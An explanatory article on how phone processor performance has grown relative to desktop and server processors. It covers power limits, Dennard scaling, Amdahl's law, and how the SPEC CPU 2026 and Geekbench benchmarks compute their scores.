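# Performance progress in phone processors compared with desktop and server processors

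## Phone, desktop and server processors, and how their progress is compared

A processor is the chip that carries out a computer's instructions. Three large classes of machine, called segments here, rely on powerful general-purpose processors: phones, desktops and laptops, and data-centre servers. Each segment has its own power limit and its own market. All three use chips made of transistors etched into silicon, but those chips can improve at different rates. Anyone who estimates how much computing the world will have in ten years has to decide whether to use one growth rate for all three segments. Comparing their rates is difficult because "faster" and "progress" each have several meanings.

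### What is on the chip

A core is a unit that can run a program by itself. *Computer Abstractions and Technology*, the opening chapter of David Patterson and John Hennessy's textbook, defines a multicore processor as one integrated circuit with several processors, or cores. Nearly all current chips are multicore. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a core works through in order. A program with a single thread uses only one core, however many the chip has, so a programmer must split the work into several threads to use the others. Some cores can hold two threads at once. According to Intel's *What Is Hyper-Threading?*, such a core works on one thread while the other is waiting, which raises the chip's total output.

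Cores keep time by a clock. Clock frequency is the number of clock cycles per second, so a 3.2 GHz core goes through 3.2 billion of them each second. Instructions per cycle is the average number of instructions the core completes in one cycle. Textbooks often use the inverse, cycles per instruction, and the time a core needs for a program is then

time = number of instructions × cycles per instruction ÷ clock frequency.

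Patterson and Hennessy compare two computers that run the same instructions. Computer A has a 4 GHz clock and needs 2.0 cycles per instruction, while computer B has a 2 GHz clock and needs 1.2. A takes 500 picoseconds per instruction and B takes 600, so A is only 1.2 times as fast, even though its clock is twice as fast. Intel advises buyers to compare clock speeds only within one brand and generation. The number of cycles per instruction also varies with the program, so neither it nor clock speed alone gives a chip's speed.

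A chip can have different kinds of cores. Intel builds desktop chips with large performance-cores, which have high clock frequencies and complete many instructions per cycle, and small efficient-cores, several of which fit in the space of one large core. Phone chips have a similar mix. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the SM8850, a Qualcomm chip in several 2025 phones, as having two cores with a 4.6 GHz clock and six with a 3.62 GHz clock. A single-thread test of that chip measures only one of its two fast cores.

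A graphics processor, or GPU, has many simpler cores that perform the same kind of operation on many pieces of data at once. Designers first made it for drawing images, and programmers later found that it suits any job with a lot of repetitive arithmetic. A neural processing unit, or NPU, is more specialized still. It speeds up the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's work, using low-precision numbers of, for example, 8 bits instead of 32. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) describes a common design that pairs a matrix unit for the multiplications with a vector unit for everything else, and has each thread operate on a large block of data. An NPU does a lot of arithmetic for little power, but it is less flexible because, as Cai and colleagues note, it usually needs its vendor's own software and supports a restricted set of operations.

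Vendors rate NPUs by peak TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. These are usually 8-bit operations, whereas a CPU's rating normally refers to 32-bit numbers, and TOPS figures at different precisions are not directly comparable. The distinction between types of processor is also becoming less clear. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* that the GPU cores in Apple's A19 Pro phone chip contain their own matrix units.

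In a phone, all of these sit on one piece of silicon, the system-on-chip, beside units for the camera image, video, audio and networking. They share one main memory, so memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from that memory, can limit all of them at once. Hill and Reddi (2019), in *Accelerator Level Parallelism*, examined chip layouts from Apple, Qualcomm, Samsung and Huawei and found that CPU cores took up much less than half of the area in every one. When such a phone records 4K video, the frames pass through a series of specialised units, and the CPU mostly coordinates them. A CPU score therefore measures only a minority of the chip that a phone maker pays for.

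A desktop may have its GPU on a separate card with its own memory and fans. A data centre may add AI accelerators, which are chips built to train and run neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. The choice of chip to represent each segment therefore matters a good deal, because comparing a phone CPU with a server CPU is different from comparing a phone NPU with a data-centre accelerator.

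### What each kind of machine needs

In *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2012), the first chapter of their more advanced textbook, Hennessy and Patterson list the main design issues for each class of computer. For phones and tablets, these are cost, energy, media performance and responsiveness. For desktops, the ratio of price to performance comes first, followed by energy and graphics. For servers, the issues are throughput, availability, scalability and energy. The chapter's price ranges for the processor, which are now old, are $10 to $100 in a phone, $50 to $500 in a desktop and $200 to $2,000 in a server.

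A phone runs on a battery, has no fan, and has to lose its heat through a case that somebody may be holding, so its power budget is only a few watts. Its work comes in short bursts. Vijay Janapa Reddi, a professor of computer engineering, wrote on the blog Computer Architecture Today that an average smartphone session lasts under five minutes, with long idle stretches between touches. The chip can run fast to finish a frame and then idle. At 60 frames per second, it has 16.67 milliseconds to do everything a frame requires, and the user sees a late frame as a stutter.

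Desktops have fans, run on wall power and can draw about a hundred watts or more, and their buyers mostly weigh speed against price. The segment also includes laptops, which Hennessy and Patterson say have made up more than half of the desktop computers built each year since 2008. A thin laptop is much more like a phone than a gaming tower is, so a comparison with "desktops" should specify the kind.

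Servers handle requests from many people at once, over a network, day and night. A server chip may have a power budget of several hundred watts. Its owner cares how many requests it completes per second and what each one costs. Hennessy and Patterson give the example of a very large data centre with $70 million of computers and networking gear, where a 10% improvement in performance for the price saves $7 million. In the same example, power and cooling account for 80% of the cost of the $90 million building.

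### Five quantities under one word

The first distinction is between response time, the time from the start of a task to its end, and throughput, the work completed per unit of time. Patterson and Hennessy illustrate it with aeroplanes. Concorde carried 132 passengers at 1,350 miles per hour, and a Boeing 747 carries 470 at 610. Concorde got a passenger across the ocean sooner, but the 747 has the higher throughput, at 286,700 passenger-miles per hour against 178,200. A faster core improves both response time and throughput. Extra cores raise throughput, but they shorten a task's response time only if a programmer has split the task up or it was waiting in a queue.

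Single-thread performance is how fast one core finishes a sequential task. A chip's throughput is how much work it completes per second with all its cores busy. The time taken to finish a single task does not always measure single-thread performance, because the task may run on many cores. SPEC, the non-profit body behind a leading family of processor benchmarks, allows this in the tests it scores by time. For any fixed task, "X is *n* times as fast as Y" means that Y takes *n* times as long.

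Performance per watt is throughput divided by power. Suppose a phone chip completes 1,000 tasks an hour on 4 watts and a server chip completes 60,000 on 400 watts. The server chip has 60 times the throughput, but the phone chip completes 250 tasks per watt-hour and the server chip only 150. The phone chip would suit someone trying to save battery, and the server chip would suit someone with a deadline. The result also depends on which components the power measurement includes, since a phone's screen can draw power throughout the test.

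Performance per dollar can mislead in a similar way. Apple does not sell its phone chips separately, so a comparison may have to use the price of the whole phone, including its camera and screen, while buyers can get a desktop or server processor by itself. Performance per dollar can also rise in years when the fastest chip hardly improves, if chips that match last year's speed become cheap.

A phone chip reaches its peak speed while cool and drops to a lower sustained speed once it has warmed up. Phones have no fan, and *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system lowers the chip's clock frequency when the chip passes a temperature limit. Geyko and colleagues add that a short request to a language model seldom slows the chip this way, because it ends within seconds and the phone cools before the next one, whereas a training job of several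 hours runs almost entirely in the slowed state. Desktop chips slow down in the same way, but less. Intel, for example, publishes a base frequency and a higher turbo frequency that the chip reaches when heat allows.

Whether peak or sustained speed is the better measure depends on the use. Reddi objected to steady, long-running benchmarks on phones because real phone applications are interactive and bursty, so the tests can lead designers to fix the wrong bottleneck. This objection is persuasive for tasks such as opening a web page, where peak speed is the better guide. It is much less persuasive for estimates of installed capacity, the operations per second that all existing machines could perform at full load, because phones slow down under sustained load.

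### Growth rates and doubling times

Progress compounds, so the usual summary is an annual growth rate. If a score goes from *P*₀ to *P*₁ in *n* years, the rate *g* is

*g* = (*P*₁ ÷ *P*₀)^(1/*n*) − 1.

A line of chips whose score rises from 100 to 193 points in five years has improved by about 14% a year. Averaging the yearly percentages slightly overstates growth when the rate varies. For example, growth of 40% in one year and none in the next averages 20%, but two years at 20% would produce a total gain of 44%. The correct annual rate is 18.3%.

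The doubling time is the number of years after which (1 + *g*) multiplied by itself reaches 2:

*T* = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*).

Speed doubles in about 5.3 years at 14% a year (0.693 ÷ 0.131) and in a little over 23 years at 3% (0.693 ÷ 0.0296). Over a decade, it grows to 3.7 times its starting level at 14% and 1.3 times at 3%. Small errors in the rate also compound, so a forecast that uses 14% when the correct rate is 10% will be about 43% too high after ten years.

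### Gaps and divergence

A gap is the ratio between two segments' performance at one date. The segments diverge when the gap widens over time because their growth rates differ, and converge when it narrows. Showing divergence requires measurements from at least two dates, so a large gap at one date is not evidence of divergence.

For example, a hypothetical phone chip's score might start at 100 points and grow by 20% a year, while a desktop chip's starts at 400 and grows by 10%.

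| Year | Phone | Desktop | Gap (desktop ÷ phone) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 400 | 4.0 | 300 |
| 5 | 249 | 644 | 2.6 | 395 |
| 10 | 619 | 1,037 | 1.7 | 418 |
| 15 | 1,541 | 1,671 | 1.1 | 130 |
| 16 | 1,849 | 1,838 | 0.99 | −11 |

The phone's score grows twice as fast in percentage terms but is still behind after fifteen years. The ratio between the two scores shrinks by a factor of 1.2 ÷ 1.1 each year, while the difference in points grows until the eighth year. Plotted on an ordinary axis, the scores therefore move apart until then. On a logarithmic axis, where equal ratios take up equal distances, they converge from the start. The ratio is the better guide here, because growth is multiplicative and a benchmark's points are an arbitrary unit. The difference does matter when calculating total capacity, because operations per second can be added together.

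### What has to be fixed before the question has an answer

Whether phone processors improve faster than desktop and server processors depends on the measure used. Two of these segments can converge in single-thread performance while diverging in throughput.

The choice of years also affects the comparison. Suppose a phone line scores 100, then 200 five years later and 230 five years after that, while a desktop line improves by a steady 8% a year. The phone line improves much faster than the desktop line in the first five years (15% a year), much more slowly in the next five (under 3%), and slightly faster over the whole decade (8.7%).

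The last choice is between the best chip on sale and the average machine in use. The best chip shows what engineers can do within a power budget. The average machine also reflects how many people buy cheap models and how long owners keep their machines. If owners replace machines at a constant rate and the mix of models stays the same, the average trails new chips by a fixed number of years and improves just as fast. If owners start keeping machines longer, the average improves more slowly even if new chips don't. For example, if new phones improve by 20% a year and the typical phone in use goes from two years old to three over five years, the typical phone has moved through only four years of chip progress, and its speed has grown by roughly 16% a year.

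## What limits on power and heat predict

The same equations govern how fast a chip can run in a phone, a desktop or a server. These machines differ mainly in their power budgets, and that difference is enough to predict, without benchmarks, where phones should catch up with larger machines and where they should not.

### Why a faster clock costs so much power

The number of instructions in the run-time equation depends largely on the program and the compiler. To make a core faster, a designer therefore has to lower the cycles per instruction or raise the frequency, and both increase power use.

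A circuit uses energy when it switches, because current has to charge a small capacitance up to the supply voltage. The power that goes into switching, or dynamic power, is

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

where capacitance is the amount the chip switches in an average cycle. If the voltage stays the same, a 10% faster clock takes 10% more power, and the program uses the same energy as before because it finishes sooner. But transistors switch faster only at a higher voltage, so beyond some frequency the voltage has to rise too. If it rises in proportion, power grows with the cube of frequency: a 10% faster clock takes 33% more power, and a 20% slower one takes only about half.

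The cube rule is an approximation. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, found that energy per operation in one set of test circuits rose with voltage to the power of 2.5, not 2, because capacitance depends on voltage. Extra speed also takes much more energy at higher voltages. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues calculated that a small increase in the speed of a very simple circuit took about 60 times as much extra energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

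The cube rule also favours slower cores when the work can be split between them. Two cores at 80% speed use about as much power as one at full speed (2 × 0.8³ = 1.02) and do 60% more work. In Itdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice*, the AMD executive Madhu Rangarajan expects some customers to make a similar trade by capping a 600 W server chip at, for example, 400 W. By the cube rule, this would slow the chip by about 13%.

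### Dennard scaling and its end

For about thirty years, smaller transistors made up for much of the extra power that faster clocks use. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM described what happens if engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. If that factor is 1.41, the square root of 2, capacitance and voltage both fall by a factor of 1.41, so the energy of each switch falls by a factor of 1.41³, or about 2.8. The transistors can switch 1.41 times as often, and twice as many fit into the same area. Together, these changes leave the heat per square millimetre the same as before, which engineers call Dennard scaling.

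Designers of desktop processors raised clock frequency faster than Dennard's rule allowed. According to Horowitz and colleagues, frequency roughly doubled with each generation of transistors, partly because designers cut the work on each instruction into shorter steps. Power per unit of area rose about 30-fold, so the chips got hotter even though voltages were roughly following the rule.

The rule failed because voltage could not keep falling. To switch quickly, a transistor needs a supply voltage well above its threshold, the voltage at which it turns on. Lowering the supply without losing speed means lowering the threshold too. But a transistor leaks a little current even when off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Shrinking the transistor does not help, because the relevant limit depends on temperature.

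Horowitz and colleagues found that supply voltage fell slowly, if at all, from the 130-nanometre generation onwards. Dennard and colleagues judged that high-performance chips reached the limit of voltage reduction at the 90-nanometre generation, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts. They argued that lowering the supply and threshold voltages further in the next generation would have raised total power for the same performance. With the voltage fixed, shrinking transistor dimensions by a factor of 1.41 still gives twice as many transistors in the same area, and faster ones, but power per unit of area doubles each time.

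In May 2004 Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, largely because of their power consumption. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, dates the switch to multicore chips to 2005. Dennard and colleagues recommended this solution. They projected that, from the 65- to the 32-nanometre generation, a modest cut in voltage would let a designer put four times as many processors on a chip, each about 32% faster, with no increase in total power. The projection assumed that manufacturers could make transistors much more uniform.

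Dennard scaling ended for phone chips too, since the same physics applies to their transistors. The change affected desktops first because their fastest chips were already near the limit of about 100 W that ordinary cooling could handle at a reasonable price and noise level. Phone chips still had simple cores and slow clocks, so they had room to improve.

### The catch-up argument

Phones might be expected to gain on desktops because they started with simple cores, and engineers already knew from desktops how to make cores faster. Phone designers could adopt those methods quickly, so single-thread performance would rise faster in phones than in desktops until phone cores reached their own power limit. *Mobile CPU's Rise to Power* (Halpern, Zhu and Reddi, 2016) estimated that phone processors had adopted more than 20 years of desktop techniques in seven years.

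Three of these techniques matter most, and all three lower the average number of cycles per instruction. A core with wide issue starts several instructions in each cycle. Out-of-order execution lets the core work on a later instruction while an earlier one waits for data. Large caches keep recently used data in fast memory on the chip, so the core waits less often.

Phones began with simple cores. The 2009 Motorola Droid, the oldest phone in the study by Halpern and colleagues, had one core with a 600 MHz clock and 256 kilobytes of second-level cache. The core could start two instructions per cycle, but only in program order. The next Arm core design in the study, the Cortex-A9 of 2010, introduced out-of-order execution, and the Cortex-A15 of 2013 could start three instructions per cycle. By 2014 one phone had a 2.5 GHz clock.

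The techniques were well established, since desktop designers developed them in a period that Hennessy dates to 1982–2005. But wide, out-of-order cores need many more transistors and more energy per instruction, so the Droid's designers could not simply have copied a desktop core. Phones also needed better manufacturing, and the chips in the same study went from a 45-nanometre process in 2010 to a 14-nanometre process in 2015. Phones could catch up because the techniques were already known, but the timing depended largely on smaller transistors.

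Phone designers moved quickly. Arm released at least one new core design in each of the six years to 2015, while Intel significantly changed its desktop core design only four times. One reason adoption could be so fast is that these techniques, unlike adding cores, speed up existing programs without any change to the software.

The prediction that phones would catch up also assumes that desktop progress slowed, because phones copying desktop designs at the same pace would never get closer. Hennessy explains why single cores became hard to improve. A core that starts four instructions per cycle and processes each in 15 steps has about 60 instructions in progress, of which about 15 are branches, or points where the program may go one of two ways. The core has to predict which way each branch will go. To get all 15 right 90% of the time, it must predict each one correctly about 99.3% of the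 time. A wrong prediction wastes the work that follows it and the energy that work used. Desktop cores kept improving after 2005, but more slowly, as Hennessy and Patterson's growth rates show.

The least successful part of Halpern and colleagues' argument is the prediction that phone clock frequencies would "saturate soon", as desktop clocks had when chips reached 100 W. Their measurements suggested a limit of about 1.5 W for a single phone core. Ten years later, Digital Citizen's *Apple A20 Pro Hits 4,719 Single Core Score in Early Geekbench Leak* gives the clock of Apple's newest phone chip as about 4.93 GHz, up from 4.26 GHz a year earlier and nearly twice the fastest clock in the 2016 study.

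Phone makers got past the apparent limit partly by giving a single core more power. In Notebookcheck's *Apple toys with the competition* (March 2026), Apple's A18 Pro phone chip drew 3.5 to 4 W in a single-core test lasting about ten minutes. The test ran in a laptop, whose larger case sheds heat more easily than a phone's, but the chip's draw was still more than twice 1.5 W. The actual limit for one phone core is therefore the power budget of the whole phone.

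Phone cores have nearly used up the speed they can gain by drawing more power. If a core already takes 4 W and the phone can sustain about 6 W, giving the core all 6 W would raise its power by about half but, by the cube rule, its speed by only about 14%. After that, phone cores have to improve in the same ways as desktop cores, through better transistors and better designs.

### One core at a time, and all of them

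One busy core cannot make good use of a desktop's or a server's full power budget. Hennessy gives the example of a 24-core Intel server chip with a 165 W limit, whose cores run at 2.2 GHz when all are busy, though one core alone can reach 3.4 GHz. Hennessy estimates that running all 24 at 3.4 GHz would take 255 W, or about 11 W each. That estimate multiplies 165 W by the ratio of the two frequencies, which assumes that the voltage stays the same. If voltage had to rise in proportion to frequency, the cube rule would give about 610 W in total, or 25 W per core. Either way, a single-threaded program cannot use most of the 165 W. Extra voltage soon gives very little extra speed, and too much of it shortens a chip's life.

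As a simplified example, suppose a phone has a power budget of 5 W, a desktop 150 W and a server chip 500 W, and all of that power goes to the cores. All three use the same core, which takes 4 W at its maximum speed, close to Notebookcheck's reading for the A18 Pro. The phone can then run one core at maximum speed, while the desktop can run 37 at the same time and the server 125.

However, designers can run cores below full speed. In the table, the phone has six cores, the desktop 16 and the server 128, and each core is slowed according to the cube rule until the chip fits its power budget.

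| | Phone | Desktop | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power budget | 5 W | 150 W | 500 W |
| Speed of one core working alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Number of cores | 6 | 16 | 128 |
| Power per core, all busy | 0.83 W | 4 W | 3.9 W |
| Speed per core, all busy | 0.59 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Throughput | 3.6 | 16 | 127 |
| Throughput relative to the phone | 1 | 4.5 | 36 |

With one core busy, the three chips are equally fast. With all cores busy, the desktop does 4.5 times as much work as the phone, and the server does 36 times as much. The server's lead is smaller than its hundredfold advantage in power because the phone's cores run slowly, and slow cores do more work per watt (0.71 units for the phone and 0.25 for the server).

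The desktop in the example uses only 64 W of its 150 W. Real desktop chips use more power per core to reach higher clocks, so their lead over phones is somewhat larger than the table shows.

The result depends heavily on how far the phone can lower its voltage. Under the cube rule, it falls to 59% of the maximum. If the voltage could fall only to 80%, the phone's cores would have to slow to about a third of full speed to stay within 5 W. Its throughput would then be just under 2, and the server's lead would grow to about 65. Real phone chips partly avoid this problem by using smaller cores for some of the work. According to Tom's Guide's *iPhone 18 Pro benchmarks*, the A20 Pro has two fast cores and four efficiency cores.

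The three budgets are close to those of real products. In a September 2026 test by the YouTube channel Geekerwan, reported in Menow's *iPhone 18 Pro Max*, Apple's largest new phone levelled off at 5.9 W, its predecessor at 5.4 W and the OnePlus 15 at 6.1 W. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's 256-core Epyc 9996 'Venice' claims up to a 3.4x jump* covers 2026 server chips, including one with 128 cores and a limit of 500 W, as in the table. The largest has 256 cores and a limit of 600 W, or about 2.3 W per core.

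That 256-core chip is also relevant to an older worry about "dark silicon", the idea that chips would have to leave many of their cores switched off for lack of power. Hennessy estimated in 2019 that a future 64-core chip limited to 180 W could keep only 46 of its cores active. AMD instead fits many cores into a power budget by running them more slowly, with a base clock of 2.55 GHz against a peak of 4.1 GHz. The chip's power limit is also more than three times 180 W.

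### Amdahl's law

Throughput is worth having only if there is enough work to keep the cores busy. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of a single task on *n* cores when a fraction *s* of its original run time has to happen in sequence:

speedup = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*).

If 10% of a task is sequential, six cores finish it 4 times as fast as one core, 16 cores 6.4 times as fast and 128 cores 9.3 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. The server in the example has 21 times as many cores as the phone, but for this task it gains only 2.3 times as much speed from them. Even when only 1% of the task is sequential, 64 cores give a speedup of 39. Cores waiting for the sequential part to finish may still use power, so a poorly divided task can waste energy as well as chip area.

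Extra cores therefore do little for a task that has a long sequential part, or for one limited by memory bandwidth, where the cores already spend their time waiting for data. Many phone apps have long sequential parts. Halpern and colleagues measured how many cores seven popular apps kept busy on a four-core phone from 2014. The averages ranged from 1.3 for a fighting game to 2.5 for a photo editor, with Facebook at 1.7. A second core still helped some of these apps by taking over background jobs.

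The law constrains data centres much less. A web server with 10,000 requests to answer can spread them across its cores without splitting any of them. Batch jobs, such as converting thousands of videos, also divide easily. The owner of a data centre can therefore use the 36-fold lead in the table, though it is largely irrelevant to somebody opening an app.

### Three predictions

Power limits lead to predictions about single-thread speed, throughput and sustained speed, and published measurements can contradict any of them.

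The ratio of the best desktop single-thread score to the best phone score should have fallen since about 2009 and should level off near 1, because one core needs only a few watts to run close to its best speed. A ratio that stayed flat or grew would count against the catch-up argument. Tom's Hardware's *Apple's A19 Pro beats Ryzen 9 9950X in single-thread Geekbench tests* reports one early result, from September 2025, in which the phone chip scored higher. A large and lasting phone lead would be harder to explain, since desktop makers can adopt good core designs from phones just as phone makers once did from desktops.

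When all cores are busy on work that divides well among them, desktops should continue to have several times the throughput of phones, and the largest server chips tens of times. The gap between phones and servers may widen, because server power limits have grown faster. Halpern and colleagues put the design limit for phone chips in 2014 and 2015 at 3.5 W. Geekerwan's measured limit of 5.9 W is about 1.7 times as high, although a design target and a measured limit are not quite the same. Hennessy's 2019 example of a large server chip had a limit of 165 W, and AMD's largest in 2026 has a limit of 600 W, which is 3.6 times as high. The prediction would be wrong if phone throughput came within a factor of two or three of the best server chips.

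The drop from peak to sustained speed should be largest in phones, because phone makers build chips that can briefly use much more power than the phone can shed as heat. In two Samsung phones that Halpern and colleagues examined, the manufacturer's estimate of peak CPU power was more than twice the 3.5 W target for the whole chip. By the cube rule, halving the power lowers speed by about 21%. DonanımHaber's *iPhone 18 Pro Max uzun oyun testinde fark attı* describes a 34-minute test with the game Resident Evil 4. The iPhone 17 Pro Max fell from about 35 frames per second to 26 (26%), and the iPhone 18 Pro Max fell from 44 to 35 (20%). These drops are close to the rule's figure, though a game depends more on the GPU than on the CPU cores.

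A comparison with servers has to keep the number of busy cores the same, because the prediction concerns one unchanged task, measured in its first minute and again half an hour later. AMD's 256-core chip slows from as much as 4.1 GHz towards 2.55 GHz when all its cores are busy, a larger drop than either iPhone's. But this drop starts as soon as the cores are busy, because more of them share the power.

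Cooling also varies between phones. In Geekerwan's tests, a gaming phone with a built-in fan sustained 5.9 W with the fan off and 7.3 W with it at full speed, which by the cube rule allows about 7% more speed. Reviewers disagree about Apple's latest cooling system. Geekerwan found that the iPhone 18 Pro Max sustained more power than its predecessor at a lower temperature, and Pandey (2026), in *iPhone 18 Pro turns up the charging speed*, reports tests suggesting that the smaller iPhone 18 Pro also runs cooler under load. But Herbrich, in *Test Apple iPhone 18 Pro*, judged the smaller phone's cooling less efficient than its predecessor's.

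## Benchmarks that run on every kind of machine: SPEC CPU and Geekbench

To compare a phone's CPU with a server's, a tester has to run the same programs on both. Most published comparisons of phone and desktop CPUs use one of two benchmark families, SPEC CPU or Geekbench. SPEC publishes SPEC CPU, mainly for people who design and buy servers. Primate Labs, a Canadian software company, publishes Geekbench, which anyone can install on a phone or computer and run in a few minutes. Both organisations released a new version in 2026.

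### How running times become a score

SPEC starts from programs that people use for real work, such as a database and a Python interpreter. It runs each program on a reference machine and publishes the time. A tester then runs the same program on another machine and calculates

ratio = time on the reference machine ÷ time on the tested machine.

The score is the geometric mean of these ratios: the tester multiplies all *n* of them together and takes the *n*th root. Suppose a benchmark has three programs, with these running times:

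| Program | Reference | Phone | Desktop | Phone's ratio | Desktop's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 600 s | 100 s | 50 s | 6 | 12 |
| Database | 400 s | 100 s | 100 s | 4 | 4 |
| Photo editor | 900 s | 100 s | 200 s | 9 | 4.5 |

The phone's ratios and the desktop's ratios each multiply to 216. The cube root of 216 is 6, so both machines score 6.0, although the desktop compiles twice as fast and the phone edits photos twice as fast.

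An ordinary average would give 6.33 for the phone and 6.83 for the desktop, which puts the desktop 8% ahead. If the reference machine had instead taken 300, 400 and 1,800 seconds, the ordinary averages would be 8.33 and 6.33, and the phone would be 32% ahead, but the geometric means would still be equal. SPEC points out that its choice of reference machine (a Lenovo server with a 32-core Arm chip from 2019) therefore has no effect on how two other machines compare.

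The geometric mean also limits how much one program can affect the score. Doubling the speed of one program out of three raises the score by 26%, but doubling one out of 14 raises it by only 5%. The choice of programs still affects the score, because a chip's ratios vary a lot. jia.je's *SPEC INT 2026 Intel i9 12900KS O3 GCC 16* lists a desktop chip's ratios as 8.37 for the chess program Stockfish, 4.53 for the database SQLite and 3.80 for Cppcheck, which looks for errors in source code. The chip's overall score on 14 programs is 5.17, and it would be 4.98 without Stockfish.

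Primate Labs scores Geekbench in nearly the same way. Version 6 has two groups of tests, and each group's score is a geometric mean (Primate Labs, 2024). Integer tests, such as compressing files, work mostly with whole numbers. Floating-point tests, such as applying photo filters, calculate with fractions. The overall score is an ordinary weighted average, with 65% for the integer group and 35% for the floating-point group.

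Because of that last step, the choice of reference machine slightly affects how chips compare. A chip with 3,000 points in the integer group and 4,000 in the floating-point group ties with one that has 3,350 in both. If the reference chip had been 20% faster at floating-point work, the second chip would lead by about 1%.

### SPEC CPU 2026

SPEC released SPEC CPU 2026 on 5 May 2026 to replace the 2017 version (SPEC, 2026). A committee evaluated more than 70 applications and made 52 benchmarks from 38 of them. The benchmarks form four suites, with separate SPECspeed and SPECrate suites for integer and floating-point programs.

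In SPECspeed, the tester runs one copy of each program, which may use many threads, and calculates the ratio as above. In SPECrate, the tester runs several copies at once, each with a single thread, and multiplies the ratio by the number of copies. In SPEC's example, the reference machine finishes one copy of an Othello program in 638 seconds. A machine that finishes four copies in 294.95 seconds gets 4 × 638 ÷ 294.95, or 8.65.

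SPECrate measures single-thread performance when run with one copy, but SPECspeed does not, despite its name. *New server-focused SPEC CPU 2026 benchmarking suite*, from Tom's Hardware, gives early results for both measures on the integer programs. In SPECrate, a MacBook Pro with Apple's M5 Pro chip scored 82.7 with 18 copies, and the best server listed scored 1,270 with 768 copies, 15 times as much. In SPECspeed, the MacBook scored 3.9 and the best server scored 8.26, only about twice as much, even though that server ran 512 threads. As Amdahl's law predicts, extra cores help far more when each one has its own job.

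SPEC sets detailed rules for published results. The tester runs each program three times and takes the median, or twice and takes the slower run. SPEC supplies the programs as source code, which the tester compiles into instructions for the chip. For a "base" score, the tester has to use the same compiler settings for every program in the suite. For an optional "peak" score, the tester may tune the settings for each program separately. Testers may publish results that do not follow all the rules if they label them as estimates.

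Phones have too little memory for the large runs. SPEC requires at least 64 GB for SPECspeed, up from 16 GB in the 2017 version, and measured 49.3 GB in use when it tested the programs before release. Even expensive phones usually have only 12 or 16 GB. SPECrate needs 2 GB per copy, so a phone can easily run one copy. Running a copy on each of the eight cores in a Qualcomm phone chip would take 16 GB, leaving nothing for the operating system on a 16 GB phone.

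Software is another obstacle, since SPEC supplies its tools for Linux, macOS and Windows but not for Android or iOS. A poster for a May conference (SPEC, 2026) lists "tablets, mobiles" among the supported platforms, but for phones this is true only of SPECrate, and only if testers adapt the tools themselves. The press release instead describes the suites as "primarily for servers" and as a source of insight into smaller devices.

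### Why SPEC left out llama.cpp and Geekbench added Whisper

Every processor has an architecture, the set of instructions it can carry out. Phone chips and Apple's Mac chips use the Arm architecture, while Intel and AMD chips use x86. Programmers who need the most speed write some of their code by hand for one architecture, in assembly language or with intrinsics, which are commands that call a chip's special instructions directly. SPEC replaces all such code with ordinary C, C++ or Fortran so that every machine runs the same program.

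This rule led the committee to drop the AI programs it had considered. *SPEC CPU* (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the committee itself, reports tests of llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, and the speech recogniser whisper.cpp. Without their intrinsics, both programs spent 95% of their time in one inefficient loop. Their speed was then limited by arithmetic, and they fetched data from main memory much less often than the versions people use, so optimising chips for that loop would not have helped anyone.

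The output of llama.cpp was also hard to check, because different machines can generate different text. The committee recorded a sequence of tokens, or pieces of text, in advance and fed it to the model during the run. This made the runs identical but made the benchmark even less like normal use.

SPEC's committee dropped the AV1 video codec and the Opus audio codec. Tom's Hardware attributes the decision to worries about bias towards committee members, but Madhav and colleagues attribute it to the codecs' heavy use of assembly code. Neither program behaved like the original once that code was removed. SPEC kept some neural-network work, including a translation program called Marian.

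Removing the hand-written code also slowed some programs that stayed in the suite. *Adaptation Fidelity of SPEC CPU2026* (2026) compared 23 of SPEC's programs with the originals on a single core of an Arm server chip. Most matched the originals' speed or ran up to 1.44 times as fast, because SPEC had also removed disk access and other overhead. Only Stockfish and the image compressor astcenc ran much slower, because they had lost their hand-tuned code.

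Primate Labs made the opposite choice for Geekbench. Its release notes, which TechSpot reproduces, list AV1 encoding, Opus encoding and live captions from the Whisper speech model among the new tests in Geekbench 7. SPEC scores are therefore a better guide to how fast a chip runs ordinary compiled code, while Geekbench scores are a better guide to how fast it runs media and AI programs that specialists have tuned for it. Madhav and colleagues write that the SPEC committee will consider allowing optional libraries for each architecture in future versions.

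### Geekbench 5, 6 and 7

Primate Labs has changed both the reference chip and the multi-core test since 2019:

| Version | Reference chip | Its score | Multi-core test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2019) | Intel Core i3-8100 | 1,000 | Every thread does a separate piece of work |
| 6 (2023) | Intel Core i7-12700 | 2,500 | Threads share one task, in every test |
| 7 (July 2026) | AMD Ryzen 7 7700 | 2,500 | Threads share one task, only in tests that model multi-threaded applications |

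Primate Labs' *Geekbench 5 CPU Workloads* (2019) describes a multi-core counterpart for every single-core test. As XDA explains, version 5 spread independent work across the threads, which scales well because the threads hardly communicate. In version 6, the threads share one job and have to coordinate. Version 7 keeps the shared jobs but leaves out tests such as the HTML5 browser, because real browsers do most of their work on one thread.

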